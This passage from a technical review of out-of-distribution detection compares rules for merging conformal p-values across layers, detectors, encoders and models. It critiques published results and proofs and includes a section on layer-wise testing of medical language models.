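The sum in C(K) is the Benjamini–Yekutieli factor, which allows for any dependence between the scores. The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. A smaller ε gives more power but requires more calibration images.

With K = 11, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the sum is 3.02 and C(K) is 6.04. The first threshold is therefore 0.1/(11 × 6.04), or about 0.0015, and the i-th threshold is i times as large. With 5,000 calibration images, a single score can trigger the alarm by itself only if at most six of those images score at least as high as the new image.

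Magesh and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most α for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets. In their proof, the realised false-alarm rate of each score at each of the K thresholds follows the beta law. If none of these K² rates is more than 1 + ε times its threshold, the argument for the corrected Simes rule applies and gives an overall false-alarm rate of at most α.

The theorem requires enough calibration images to keep the chance of failure for each of the K² rates below δ/K². For the 11 scores and δ = 10%, this takes about 10,600 images, more than twice the 5,000 that Magesh and colleagues used. The condition is stricter than necessary, because nearly all the risk comes from the smallest thresholds. With 5,000 images, the failure probabilities for all 121 rates add up to about 9%, so the guarantee would still hold at δ = 10%.

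A more serious problem is that the calibration images came from the training split of each dataset, so they had probably already been used to train the networks. The measured false-alarm rates stayed within the bound but came close to it for the ResNet34 trained on SVHN. This is surprising, because C(K) makes the test at least three times stricter than the ordinary Simes rule. Either the scores depend on each other in an unusually unfavourable way, or the p-values were too small, as they tend to be when calibration uses training images.

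The next table shows the detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate for a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Scores | SVHN | ImageNet | LSUN | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2% | 76.8% | 81.2% | 80.1% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Mahalanobis, five layers merged | 87.9% | 96.9% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Gram matrix, summed over layers | 96.0% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
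| Gram matrix, five layers merged | 95.6% | 92.6% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| All 11 scores merged | 97.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% |

On the last three datasets, nearly all the improvement comes from merging the Mahalanobis distances from five layers, and almost none from the other six scores. On SVHN, the Gram-matrix scores matter most. The merged detector is only one to five points better than the summed Gram-matrix score, the best single detector in this comparison. But with DenseNet, the Gram-matrix score fell to between 80% and 90%, while the merged detector stayed between 95% and 98%. The main benefit of merging is that the developer doesn't need to know in advance which score will work.

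Magesh and colleagues also tried a vote, which flags an image when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds. On the ResNet34, the vote detected between 81% and 91% of the OOD images, well below the merged detector's rate. A vote misses images that are extreme on only a few scores.

Merging did not always help when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution data. On the ResNet34, summing the Gram-matrix scores over layers detected 83% of iSUN images and 72% of house numbers, while merging the same scores as p-values detected 54% and 59%. This may be because the merging rule relies on the smallest p-values, whereas a sum can also use weak evidence from every layer. Magesh and colleagues did not test Fisher's rule, which can also use this weak evidence.

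They compared their rule with a Bonferroni version. At a 10% false-alarm rate, their rule detected more OOD images in 14 of 16 settings, by up to 3.5 percentage points, and tied in the other two. If they matched the measured false-alarm rates, as is usual in such comparisons, C(K) had no effect on the results, because dividing every threshold by the same constant does not change the images' ranking.

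The constant does matter to a developer who relies on the theorem. The Bonferroni version has a similar guarantee, and its threshold in the example is 0.1/(11 × 2), or about 0.0045, three times the first threshold of Magesh and colleagues' rule. Bonferroni is therefore better at catching images that are extreme on only one score. Their rule can catch an image that Bonferroni misses only when at least four p-values are small.

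### Five rules compared across layers

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared five rules for merging layer p-values in a framework called MLOD. Benjamini–Hochberg is the Simes rule, and Benjamini–Yekutieli adds a correction for dependence. The adaptive Benjamini–Hochberg procedure first estimates how many of the null hypotheses are true. The other two are Fisher's rule and the Cauchy combination test.

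The gains were largest when the score was the nearest-neighbour distance. The table gives averages over five OOD datasets for a ResNet-18, with detection rates at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Detection, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 75.9% | 95.8% | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 89.3% | 84.5% | 54.4% | 88.8% |
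| Adaptive Benjamini–Hochberg | 89.7% | 84.5% | 57.2% | 89.0% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 89.4% | 84.3% | 54.5% | 87.9% |
| Cauchy | 90.5% | 97.8% | 58.4% | 92.8% |
| Fisher | 92.5% | 96.9% | 65.2% | 93.3% |

Fisher's rule had the highest detection rate with both datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, it reduced the share of missed OOD images from 24.1% to 7.5%, followed by Cauchy at 9.5%. This agrees with Haroush and colleagues' finding that Fisher's rule works better than Simes's across layers.

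However, some of the published figures contradict each other. On LSUN scenes, the Benjamini–Hochberg version with CIFAR-10 has a detection rate of 94.9% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The detection rate can only rise as the threshold loosens, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 94.9%, or 90.1%, but the paper gives 85.9%. On textures, the minimum is 75.3% and the paper gives 65.3%. Either the AUROCs are wrong or the real false-alarm rate was above 5%.

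A higher false-alarm rate would also inflate the detection rates. Li, Li and colleagues describe a threshold for Fisher's rule that assumes independent layers, the same mistake that Haroush and colleagues found in JTLA. If they used that threshold in the experiments, part of Fisher's lead could come from extra false alarms. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so its rise from 83.4% to 93.3% with CIFAR-100 is better evidence that merging the layers helps.

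The gains were much smaller with scores based on the classifier's output. For these, Li, Li and colleagues used MSDNet, a network with a classifier at each of five depths. With CIFAR-10, Fisher's rule raised the average detection rate of the energy score from 68.0% to 70.9%, and that of the maximum softmax probability from 49.8% to 51.2%. On house numbers, both scores did worse with Fisher's rule than with the last classifier alone, and the energy score's detection rate fell from 65.9% to 60.0%.

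The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule only multiplies the Benjamini–Hochberg result by a constant, so the two should rank images in the same way. On MSDNet with the energy score, however, their average AUROCs were 67.2% and 94.0%. A difference this large must come from how Li, Li and colleagues computed the results.

### Three layers of a medical language model

Gupta and colleagues applied layer-wise testing to language models in *Polysemantic Dropout*, published in September 2025. They studied EYE-LLaMA, a model specialised in eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, one specialised in mental health. The OOD inputs were questions about COVID-19 research from the COVID-QA dataset and medical entrance exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset.

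Gupta and colleagues' score measures how easily an answer changes when part of the model is switched off. The detector first records the model's answer to a question. It then finds the 30 most active neurons in one layer and switches off the five least active among them. It reruns the question and uses a second language model to check whether the answer still has the same meaning. It continues in steps of five until the answer changes or all 30 neurons are off. They expected answers to OOD questions to change sooner, because the model should store knowledge of its own speciality more redundantly.

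They apply this test to an early, a middle and a late layer (7, 15 and 22) and compare four ways of merging the three p-values. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model and OOD questions | Layer 7 alone | Bonferroni | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
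| MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The arithmetic mean was best or tied for best throughout, and improved on the best single layer by 0.02 to 0.08. Bonferroni was never better than layer 7 alone. This may be partly because the scores are coarse. An answer can change at only six points, so the smallest of three p-values can take at most 18 values, while their mean can take up to 216, which leaves fewer ties.

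Their constant for the harmonic mean, ln K, is too small for three layers, as explained earlier. The error does not affect the AUROCs or the main results, which use the arithmetic mean with its correct constant of 2.

The measured false-alarm rates stayed below their limits for EYE-LLaMA, but for MentaLLaMA they exceeded some of the higher limits, which ranged up to 50%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough.

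Another possibility is that the experiments left out the constant. The paper's text includes it, but the step-by-step algorithm compares the plain mean with the threshold. For three independent tests, the plain mean is at most 0.1 for only 0.45% of in-distribution inputs but at most 0.5 for half of them. The false-alarm rate would therefore be far below the limit at strict settings and close to it at loose ones, much like the reported pattern. With the constant, the false-alarm rate at the 50% setting would be about 7% for independent layers and 25% for identical ones.

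The method also has trouble when switching off neurons doesn't change the answer. On EYE-LLaMA's calibration questions, switching off 30 neurons changed 91% of answers at layer 7, but only 74% at layer 15 and 56% at layer 22. Gupta and colleagues leave a layer out of the average when the answer doesn't change there. If the answer doesn't change at any layer, they treat the question as in-distribution, as they did for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions.

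Leaving layers out weakens the guarantee, because which p-values are averaged then depends on the question. A simple fix is to give unchanged answers the most normal possible score in both calibration and testing. Every question then has three valid p-values, so the standard merging rules apply.

Converting a score to a p-value preserves its ranking, so it should not change the AUROC. But for EYE-LLaMA on COVID-QA, the raw score from layer 7 has an AUROC of 0.53, and the p-value computed from it has an AUROC of 0.77. Something other than the conversion must cause the gap, perhaps the treatment of unchanged answers, so the gap is not evidence that conformal p-values improve detection.

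The score may also partly reflect a question's format. In a test on EYE-LLaMA, 41% of the questions whose answers changed most easily were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers were hardest to change. All the MedMCQA questions are multiple-choice, while MentaLLaMA's training data consist of long descriptive questions. MentaLLaMA's AUROC of 0.96 on MedMCQA could therefore come partly from recognising the multiple-choice format. A test that used the same format for in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions would show how much comes from the subject.

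## Combining different detectors, encoders and models

Tests from the layers of one network share its weights and training task, while tests that compute different statistics or use separately trained networks can differ more. In studies from 2022 to 2026, merging such tests usually prevented the worst failures, but the merged detector often did worse on a given kind of shift than the best single test. Each added test uses part of the allowed false-alarm rate, even if it does not respond to the shift.

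### Two tests on one generative model

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) combines two tests that work with any differentiable generative model. The typicality test compares an image's log-likelihood with the average for training images and flags a large difference in either direction. Rao's score test measures how strongly an image would change the model's parameters. It squares the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each parameter, divides each square by its average over the training images, and adds up the results.

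A simple model shows how each test can fail. Suppose an in-distribution input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, the number of values in a small colour photograph. The typicality test checks whether the sum of their squares is close to 3,072. Rao's test adds a group of inputs together and checks whether the sum of the squares of the resulting numbers is too large.

Suppose two OOD inputs follow the same distribution, except that all their numbers are positive. Changing the signs does not affect the squares, so the typicality test cannot detect these inputs. But the numbers no longer cancel when the inputs are added, so Rao's statistic is about 25 standard deviations above its usual value. If a single OOD input is all zeros, Rao's statistic takes its lowest possible value and Rao's test misses the input. The typicality test detects it because the sum of squares is 39 standard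 deviations below its usual value.

These examples show that the tests can complement each other, but not that they are independent. For a single input in this model, both statistics depend only on the sum of squares. Rao's test rejects when this sum is too large, and the typicality test rejects when it is too large or too small. If Fisher's rule used the threshold for independent tests, its false-alarm rate would be about 7% instead of 5%. The correlation between the two statistics would still be close to zero, because the typicality statistic rises on both sides of the average sum and Rao's statistic rises on only one.

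Bergamin and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.014 for a model trained on images of clothing, which is weak evidence that the two tests are independent. Their plot of Fisher's statistic for in-distribution images is better evidence, at least for the model they plotted, because the statistic closely followed the chi-square distribution expected for two independent tests.

### When one of the two tests fails

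The main experiments used five trained models on each of three pairs of datasets. Fisher's rule had a higher AUROC than both of its components in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The table shows some of these results, followed by two cases from the paper's appendix.

| Model | In-distribution and OOD images | Typicality | Rao's test | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ (with dropout) | clothing, digits | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
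| Glow (first version) | clothing, digits | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| PixelCNN++ (second version) | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian mixture, 100 components | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Glow (second version) | CIFAR-10, faces | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the typicality test does no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Merging it with Rao's test by Fisher's rule raises the AUROC to 0.86, but Rao's test alone reaches 0.91. The harmonic mean of the p-values, which depends more on the smaller one, reaches 0.89. For the other four models trained on clothing, Fisher's rule does better than the harmonic mean.

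A test with an AUROC below 0.5 harms the merged detector more than one with an AUROC of 0.5, because it tends to give OOD images larger p-values than in-distribution ones, so its evidence points the wrong way. In the last row, this was enough to pull the merged detector below chance.

How the images were prepared also affected which tests failed. Bergamin and colleagues had to shrink the photographs of faces to the size of CIFAR-10 images. With the first version of Glow, changing the interpolation method raised the merged AUROC from 0.54 to 0.94.

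Combining two tests also cannot make up for a lack of power in both. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Fisher's rule beat both component tests for all five models, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.59. When Bergamin and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a mixed set of images with a CIFAR-10 model, it flagged only five images at levels below 20%, and all five were in-distribution.

### One score from seven networks

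Different tests can also come from computing one score with several networks. Xue, He and colleagues (2022) do this in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* and call their method ZODE. They used seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, six in the usual way and one with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The score was the distance to the 50th-nearest training image.

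The simplest way to combine the networks is to flag an image whenever any of them flags it. With seven detectors each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, this flagged 30.1% of in-distribution images, almost exactly the 30.2% expected for independent tests. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) uses the same kind of rule with three detectors and states that setting each one to 5% does not control their joint false-alarm rate. With three detectors, that rate can reach 15%.

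ZODE instead applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the seven p-values of one image, which is equivalent to using the Simes rule. Xue and colleagues state a theorem that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit if the networks' scores are independent. The theorem is correct, since the Simes rule at a 5% level has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% for independent tests. But their proof is wrong, because it ignores the ordering of the sorted p-values when it integrates over them. For two networks at a 5% level, the proof's formula gives a probability of 1.85.

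The next table compares detection rates at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The best single network was DenseNet for iSUN and the contrastive network for all the other datasets.

| OOD images | Best single network | Seven networks merged |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 89.1% | 94.5% |
| Textures | 91.9% | 99.8% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 77.2% | 90.1% |
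| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 81.7% |

The merged detector was better on every dataset, with the largest gains where single networks missed the most. Each of the seven networks flagged at least one Places365 image that none of the others flagged. The gain was less uniform for the Mahalanobis distance. Merging raised its average detection rate from 62% to 78% over the first five datasets, but on house numbers the merged rate was 82%, below a published single-network result of 91%.

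Merging also takes more computation, because every new image must pass through all the networks. *DSDE* (2024) builds on this approach and adds a method for selecting which networks to include.

### Why the rejected rules may have been better

Xue and colleagues compared their rule with three others. One flags an image when any p-value is below 5%, another when more than half are, and the third when the average p-value is below 5%. The table gives the results for the seven CIFAR-10 networks and for a collection of five ImageNet networks.

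| Rule | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, ImageNet | Detection, ImageNet | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any network | 30.1% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 11.5% | 82.6% | 93.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5.0% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 5.1% | 71.9% | 94.0% |
| Majority | 0.4% | 95.2% | 99.9% | 6.4% | 73.2% | 93.5% |
| Average p-value | 0.0% | 72.1% | 99.98% | 2.6% | 56.0% | 93.2% |

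They rejected the average p-value because it missed so many OOD images, but they required it to be below 5%, which is extremely strict. If the seven tests were independent, only about one in-distribution image in eight million would meet that requirement. Ranking the average on held-out images, as described earlier, would give a looser threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the published AUROC for CIFAR-10 is right, the detection rate at that threshold would be at least 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for Benjamini–Hochberg. The majority rule detects almost as many OOD images as Benjamini–Hochberg, with less than a tenth of the false alarms.

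This advantage probably depends on how little the seven CIFAR-10 networks agree on in-distribution images. If their p-values are nearly independent, the average stays close to 0.5 for most in-distribution images, which separates these images widely from OOD images. However, the networks are not fully independent. A majority of them raised a false alarm on 0.36% of images, almost 20 times the rate expected from independent tests.

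On ImageNet, the false alarms overlapped much more. Five independent networks would have raised at least one false alarm on 22.6% of images, but the measured rate was 11.5%. The best rule depended on the OOD dataset. On textures, two of the five networks were much better than the other three, and Benjamini–Hochberg had an AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 93.6% for the average. On the two sets of scenes, the five networks performed similarly, and the average was about one point better. This fits the earlier theory, since the average needs evidence from most of the tests and Benjamini–Hochberg can rely on a few.

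Combining the five ImageNet networks with Benjamini–Hochberg detected 71.9% of OOD images on average, compared with 63.5% for the best single network. This result is somewhat optimistic. Xue and colleagues set the nominal false-alarm rate to 6.5% so that the measured rate would be close to 5%. For four of the networks, they also chose the number of neighbours that gave the fewest missed OOD images, which a developer could not do without knowing the shift.

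### Fourteen detectors on one ImageNet network

Dadalto and colleagues used Fisher's rule to merge the scores of 14 detectors applied to the same network, which gave an average AUROC of 89.8%. The best single detector reached 88.4%, and a plain average of the normalised scores reached 89.1% to 89.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using several scores, and Fisher's rule added about half a point over the plain average.

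The table compares Fisher's rule with three of the detectors it combines. MaxCos uses the cosine similarity between an image's features and the classifier's weights, ReAct limits unusually large activations before computing a score, and RMD is a modified Mahalanobis distance. On each dataset, one of these three was the best single detector.

| OOD dataset | Fisher, 14 detectors | MaxCos | ReAct | RMD |
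|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes close to ImageNet) | 75.8 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| NINCO | 84.3 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| Species | 88.7 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| SSB-Easy (classes far from ImageNet) | 91.0 | 89.9 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 84.9 |
| Places | 93.1 | 89.7 | 95.8 | 81.3 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 87.6 |
| Textures | 96.4 | 98.4 | 91.6 | 82.7 |

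Fisher's rule beats every individual detector on four datasets and loses to at least one on the other four. Its advantage is that it is never more than 2.7 points behind the best detector, while MaxCos, the best individual detector on average, is 8.6 points behind on SSB-Hard.

Using fewer detectors can be better still. Dadalto and colleagues evaluated every possible subset, and the best group of four averaged 91.4%. It consisted of MaxCos, ReAct, RMD and GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. GradNorm has the second-worst average of the 14 detectors, so a detector's individual performance is a poor guide to what it adds to a group. Removing the worst detector did not necessarily improve the result either.

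A score of 91.4% is possible, but a developer should not expect to reach it, because the best of the 1,001 groups of four was chosen on the same OOD data used to measure its performance. The best group also changed with the data. On SSB-Easy it contained MaxCos but not ReAct, RMD or GradNorm. When no OOD examples are available, Dadalto and colleagues recommend using all the detectors, because larger groups had better average and worst-case results.

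### The direction of the decision rule

The formula that Dadalto and colleagues print for their final decision appears to be reversed. A large value of Fisher's statistic is evidence of a shift, but the printed rule reports a shift when the probability that an in-distribution statistic would be smaller than the observed one is at most α. With α = 0.05, this would flag the 5% of in-distribution inputs that look most normal.

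The correct rule reports a shift when an in-distribution input would have a statistic at least as large with probability at most α. Input B's four weak p-values give a Fisher statistic of 20.8. If the tests are independent, about 99.2% of in-distribution inputs have a smaller value. The printed rule compares 0.992 with 0.05 and raises no alarm, whereas the correct rule compares 0.008 with 0.05 and reports a shift. Brown's correction for dependence changes only the reference distribution, so the direction of the comparison stays the same. The printed rule for windows is also reversed, because it reports a shift when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is small.

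The published AUROCs are far above 50%, so the experiments must have used the right direction, but someone who implemented the detector from the formula would get the wrong decisions.

### Results on windows of images

Dadalto and colleagues also tested small windows of images against a reference window of 1,000 in-distribution images. With three images per window, all of them shifted, Fisher's rule reached an AUROC of 95.7% on new classes from OpenImage-O and 94.3% on drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes, compared with 95.5% and 92.2% for the best single detectors. With eight shifted images, Fisher's rule could perfectly separate the OpenImage-O windows from in-distribution ones.

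The combination rule mattered much more for windows than for single images. Tippett's rule, which uses the smallest p-value, had an AUROC only 1.3 points below Fisher's on single OpenImage-O images, but 14.2 points below with windows of three. Its AUROC fell from 91.7% to 81.5%, even though three shifted images contain more evidence than one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test explains part of this drop, because it ignores whether the scores have moved in the direction that suggests out-of-distribution data, but it does not explain why Tippett's rule did so much worse than Fisher's.

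Combining tests gave no clear gain for tracking a classifier's accuracy. In a stream of increasingly corrupted images, the moving average of Fisher's statistic had an absolute correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's accuracy, the same as the maximum softmax probability alone.

### Three encoders and a two-level minimum

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) combines three pretrained encoders (networks that turn images into feature vectors): CLIP, a ResNet-50, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Its detector, EncMin2L, uses raw and rescaled versions of each encoder's features. For each version, a diffusion model estimates the likelihood of the features, and the detector converts that likelihood to a p-value using held-out in-distribution images.

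The detector then combines the six p-values in two steps. For each encoder, it takes the smaller p-value and ranks it among the corresponding values for held-out images, which makes it roughly uniform again. It then compares the smallest of the three results with a threshold, also set on held-out images.

On in-distribution images, the two versions of an encoder had a rank correlation of about 0.92, so the second version added little. Correlations between different encoders were only 0.17 to 0.39. The final threshold accounts for these correlations because it is computed from the merged values. The dependence between encoders that Bhuyan lists as a limitation is a problem for the textbook version of Tippett's test, but not for a threshold set this way.

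With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the merged detector had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on house numbers, CIFAR-100, textures and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and no single encoder reached that level on all four. The table omits textures, which every encoder detected almost perfectly, and adds two results with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. The last two columns give detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

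| In-distribution and OOD images | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 | Merged | Detection, best encoder | Detection, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.977 | 0.868 | 0.762 | 0.951 | 86% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.841 | 0.964 | 0.770 | 0.942 | 84% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.569 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 91% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.706 | 0.923 | 0.627 | 0.892 | 67% | 57% |
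| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.903 | 0.642 | 0.519 | 0.806 | 50% | 35% |

The merged detector avoids the serious weaknesses of the individual encoders. In the first three rows, its lowest AUROC is 0.942, compared with 0.841 for CLIP, the encoder with the highest minimum. But in every row, the best encoder for that shift outperforms the merged detector, which contradicts Bhuyan's statement that the merged detector consistently outperforms each encoder.

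### Why the minimum does not inherit the best encoder's power

Bhuyan supports the method with a proposition that the minimum p-value has at least as much power as the best single encoder. For any threshold τ, the smallest p-value is at least as likely to fall below τ as any given encoder's p-value, because whenever one p-value is below τ, the smallest one is too.

However, the proposition uses the same threshold for both detectors, which gives them different false-alarm rates. At τ = 0.05, one encoder has a false-alarm rate of 5%, while taking the minimum over three independent encoders raises it to 14.3%. Lowering the merged rate to 5% requires 1 − (1 − τ)³ = 0.05, or τ = 0.017. The merged detector is therefore guaranteed only the power that the best encoder has at a 1.7% false-alarm rate. If the encoders are positively correlated, the threshold can be somewhat higher.

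In the earlier new-camera example, a single test detects 64% of the shifted images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Combining it with two independent tests that do not respond to the shift, by taking the minimum p-value, lowers this to 47%. The measured losses in the table are similar in size. For example, CLIP alone detects 86% of house numbers, while the merged detector detects 69%.

The same mistake could distort the false-alarm rate in use. With three independent encoders, the final minimum is not uniform on in-distribution data, and a threshold of 0.01 would give a false-alarm rate of almost 3%. Bhuyan describes the minimum as approximately uniform, which would let a user choose a new rate by rescaling the threshold. Setting the threshold from the held-out values, which Bhuyan also suggests, avoids the problem.

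*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) claims that the product of two scores separates in-distribution from OOD inputs at least as well as the better of the two scores alone. The proof measures separation by the difference between the two groups' average scores. Multiplying a score by ten makes this difference ten times larger without changing how the inputs are ranked, so a larger difference does not imply a higher AUROC or more power.

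Bhuyan also removed each encoder in turn, which shows the cost of unhelpful tests directly.

| Encoders | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Without CLIP | 0.829 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| Without DINOv2 | 0.958 | 0.830 | 0.972 |
| Without ResNet-50 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.834 |

Removing the specialist encoder for a shift lowers the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.13. Removing one of the other encoders raises it by up to 0.012 or leaves it unchanged. With this choice of encoders, including extra ones to guard against an unknown shift therefore lowers the AUROC only slightly. The effect is larger on the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, which rises from 70% to 76% on house numbers when ResNet-50 is removed.

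### A weight that limits the weaker test

Giving the tests unequal weights can limit the dilution if a developer can estimate how useful each test is. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) does this for a related problem, predicting when an image classifier is wrong. Its method, CANARY, combines the maximum softmax probability with a feature-based distance. The method removes the directions in which the features vary most, then measures how far the remainder is from training images of the predicted class.

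The method converts both scores to p-values, using correctly classified validation images as the reference, and computes

S = w ln p(softmax) + (1 − w) ln p(distance).

Equal weights give the same ranking as Fisher's rule, as in the radar detector described earlier. Shin and Kim choose the w for which S best separates correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary validation images. The best values of w ranged from 0.70 for the network with the least informative softmax probabilities to 0.95 for networks whose probabilities were already good.

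At w = 0.95, the distance has little influence. Lowering its p-value from 1 to 0.001 has the same effect as dividing the softmax p-value by 1.4. At w = 0.70, the same reduction is equivalent to dividing the softmax p-value by 19.

Shin and Kim use S only to rank images and reject the null distribution of Fisher's rule because the two p-values are dependent. A user who wanted a stated false-alarm rate would have to calibrate S on separate held-out images.

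The merged score's AUROC was at least as high as the softmax probability's in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set, and it was never more than 0.0002 lower. The gains were also small. Average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network with the weakest softmax probabilities and by 0.0008 for one of the strongest.

The experiments give another example of a test whose advantage shrinks when it is combined with others. Measuring the distance to the predicted class instead of to all classes raised the distance's own AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, but the gain after merging was only about 0.2 points, because the softmax probability already contained most of the same information. On photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, however, using the predicted class still made the merged score more reliable.

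The method of choosing w does not carry over to OOD detection when the shift is unknown. Ordinary validation data include examples of the misclassified images a failure predictor has to find, but no OOD images, so they cannot be used to decide how to weight the OOD tests.

### When another test helps

The power of a combined test depends strongly on how many of the individual tests respond to the shift. Suppose the test statistics are independent and normally distributed, and the shift moves each useful one by two standard deviations. The table gives the power at a 5% false-alarm rate when one test is useful and when all are.

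| Number of tests | Smallest p-value, one useful | Stouffer, one useful | Smallest p-value, all useful | Stouffer, all useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% | 84% | 97% |
| 7 | 36% | 19% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 14 | 28% | 13% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Adding useless tests reduces the power of the smallest p-value more slowly than that of Stouffer's rule, which supports Bhuyan's choice of the minimum for encoders that each specialise in one kind of shift. Stouffer's rule gains more power when many tests respond to a shift.

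A test can be worth adding even if it is weaker than the existing ones. With Stouffer's rule and independent tests, a second test increases power if the shift moves its z-score more than 41% as far as it moves the first test's. As more tests are combined, this threshold rises towards half the average movement of the existing z-scores.

The requirement is stricter when the tests are correlated. If two tests have a correlation of ρ on both in-distribution and OOD inputs, the second must move by more than √(2 + 2ρ) − 1 times as much as the first. This threshold is 53% for a correlation of 0.17 and 67% for 0.39, the lowest and highest correlations between Bhuyan's encoders. It is 96% for a correlation of 0.92, as between two versions of the same encoder.

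*CORE* (2026) tries to make two scores complementary by computing them from perpendicular parts of a network's features. One measures the classifier's confidence, and the other uses the part of the features that the first leaves out. The scores had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 on held-out data, although the paper describes their failures as approximately independent. Perpendicular features can vary together, for example if blurring an image changes both parts. At those correlations, the second score has to move 61% to 67% as much as the first for an equally weighted sum to do better than the first score alone.

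In-distribution data can show that a test is redundant, but not that it is useful. Bhuyan suggests adding an encoder only if its rank correlation with each encoder already chosen is below 0.5. Random scores would pass this check, but adding them would only weaken the combined evidence. In Reehorst and Schniter's experiments, adding the same twenty scores improved detection on one set of OOD images and worsened it on another.

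Developers can partly check a test by using artificial shifts. Bhuyan blurred in-distribution images, added noise, and measured how far the average log-likelihood fell. Ranking the six encoder versions by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. However, those corruptions also include blur and noise, so both measurements used similar shifts. A second measure, meant to predict how well an encoder detects new classes, used the share of variation in log-likelihood that the class labels explain. Its rank correlation with the AUROCs on CIFAR-100 was 0.77, which is not statistically significant for six versions. Developers can check whether a test responds to shifts they can simulate, but they have much less evidence about how useful it is against other shifts.

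## Decisions about batches and streams

A detector that merges several scores of one input tests only that input. A hospital may also want to know whether this week's scans have shifted as a whole, which of 1,000 scans a doctor should check, or whether anything has changed since the model went into service. The same p-values and combination rules can help answer all these questions, but the null hypotheses and the errors that matter differ.

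| Question | Null hypothesis | Error to control |
|---|---|---|
| Is this input OOD? | This input comes from P | False alarms per input |
| Has this batch shifted? | Every input in the batch comes from P | False alarms per batch |
| Which inputs in the batch are OOD? | One hypothesis per input | Share of flagged inputs that are in-distribution |
| Has the stream changed? | Every input so far comes from P | Chance of ever raising a false alarm, or the time between false alarms |

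Whether to test a batch's average score or its individual inputs depends on whether a shift affects every input or only a few. Suppose a score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on in-distribution inputs, and a batch contains 1,000 inputs. If a shift raises every score by 0.2, a test of a single input at the 5% level detects it only 7% of the time, while a test of the batch's average at the same level almost always does. If five scores rise by 4 and the rest don't change, the test of the average detects the shift in only 16% of batches. Testing each input at a level of 0.05/1,000 detects at least one of the five 98% of the time.

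### Many simple tests or one multivariate test

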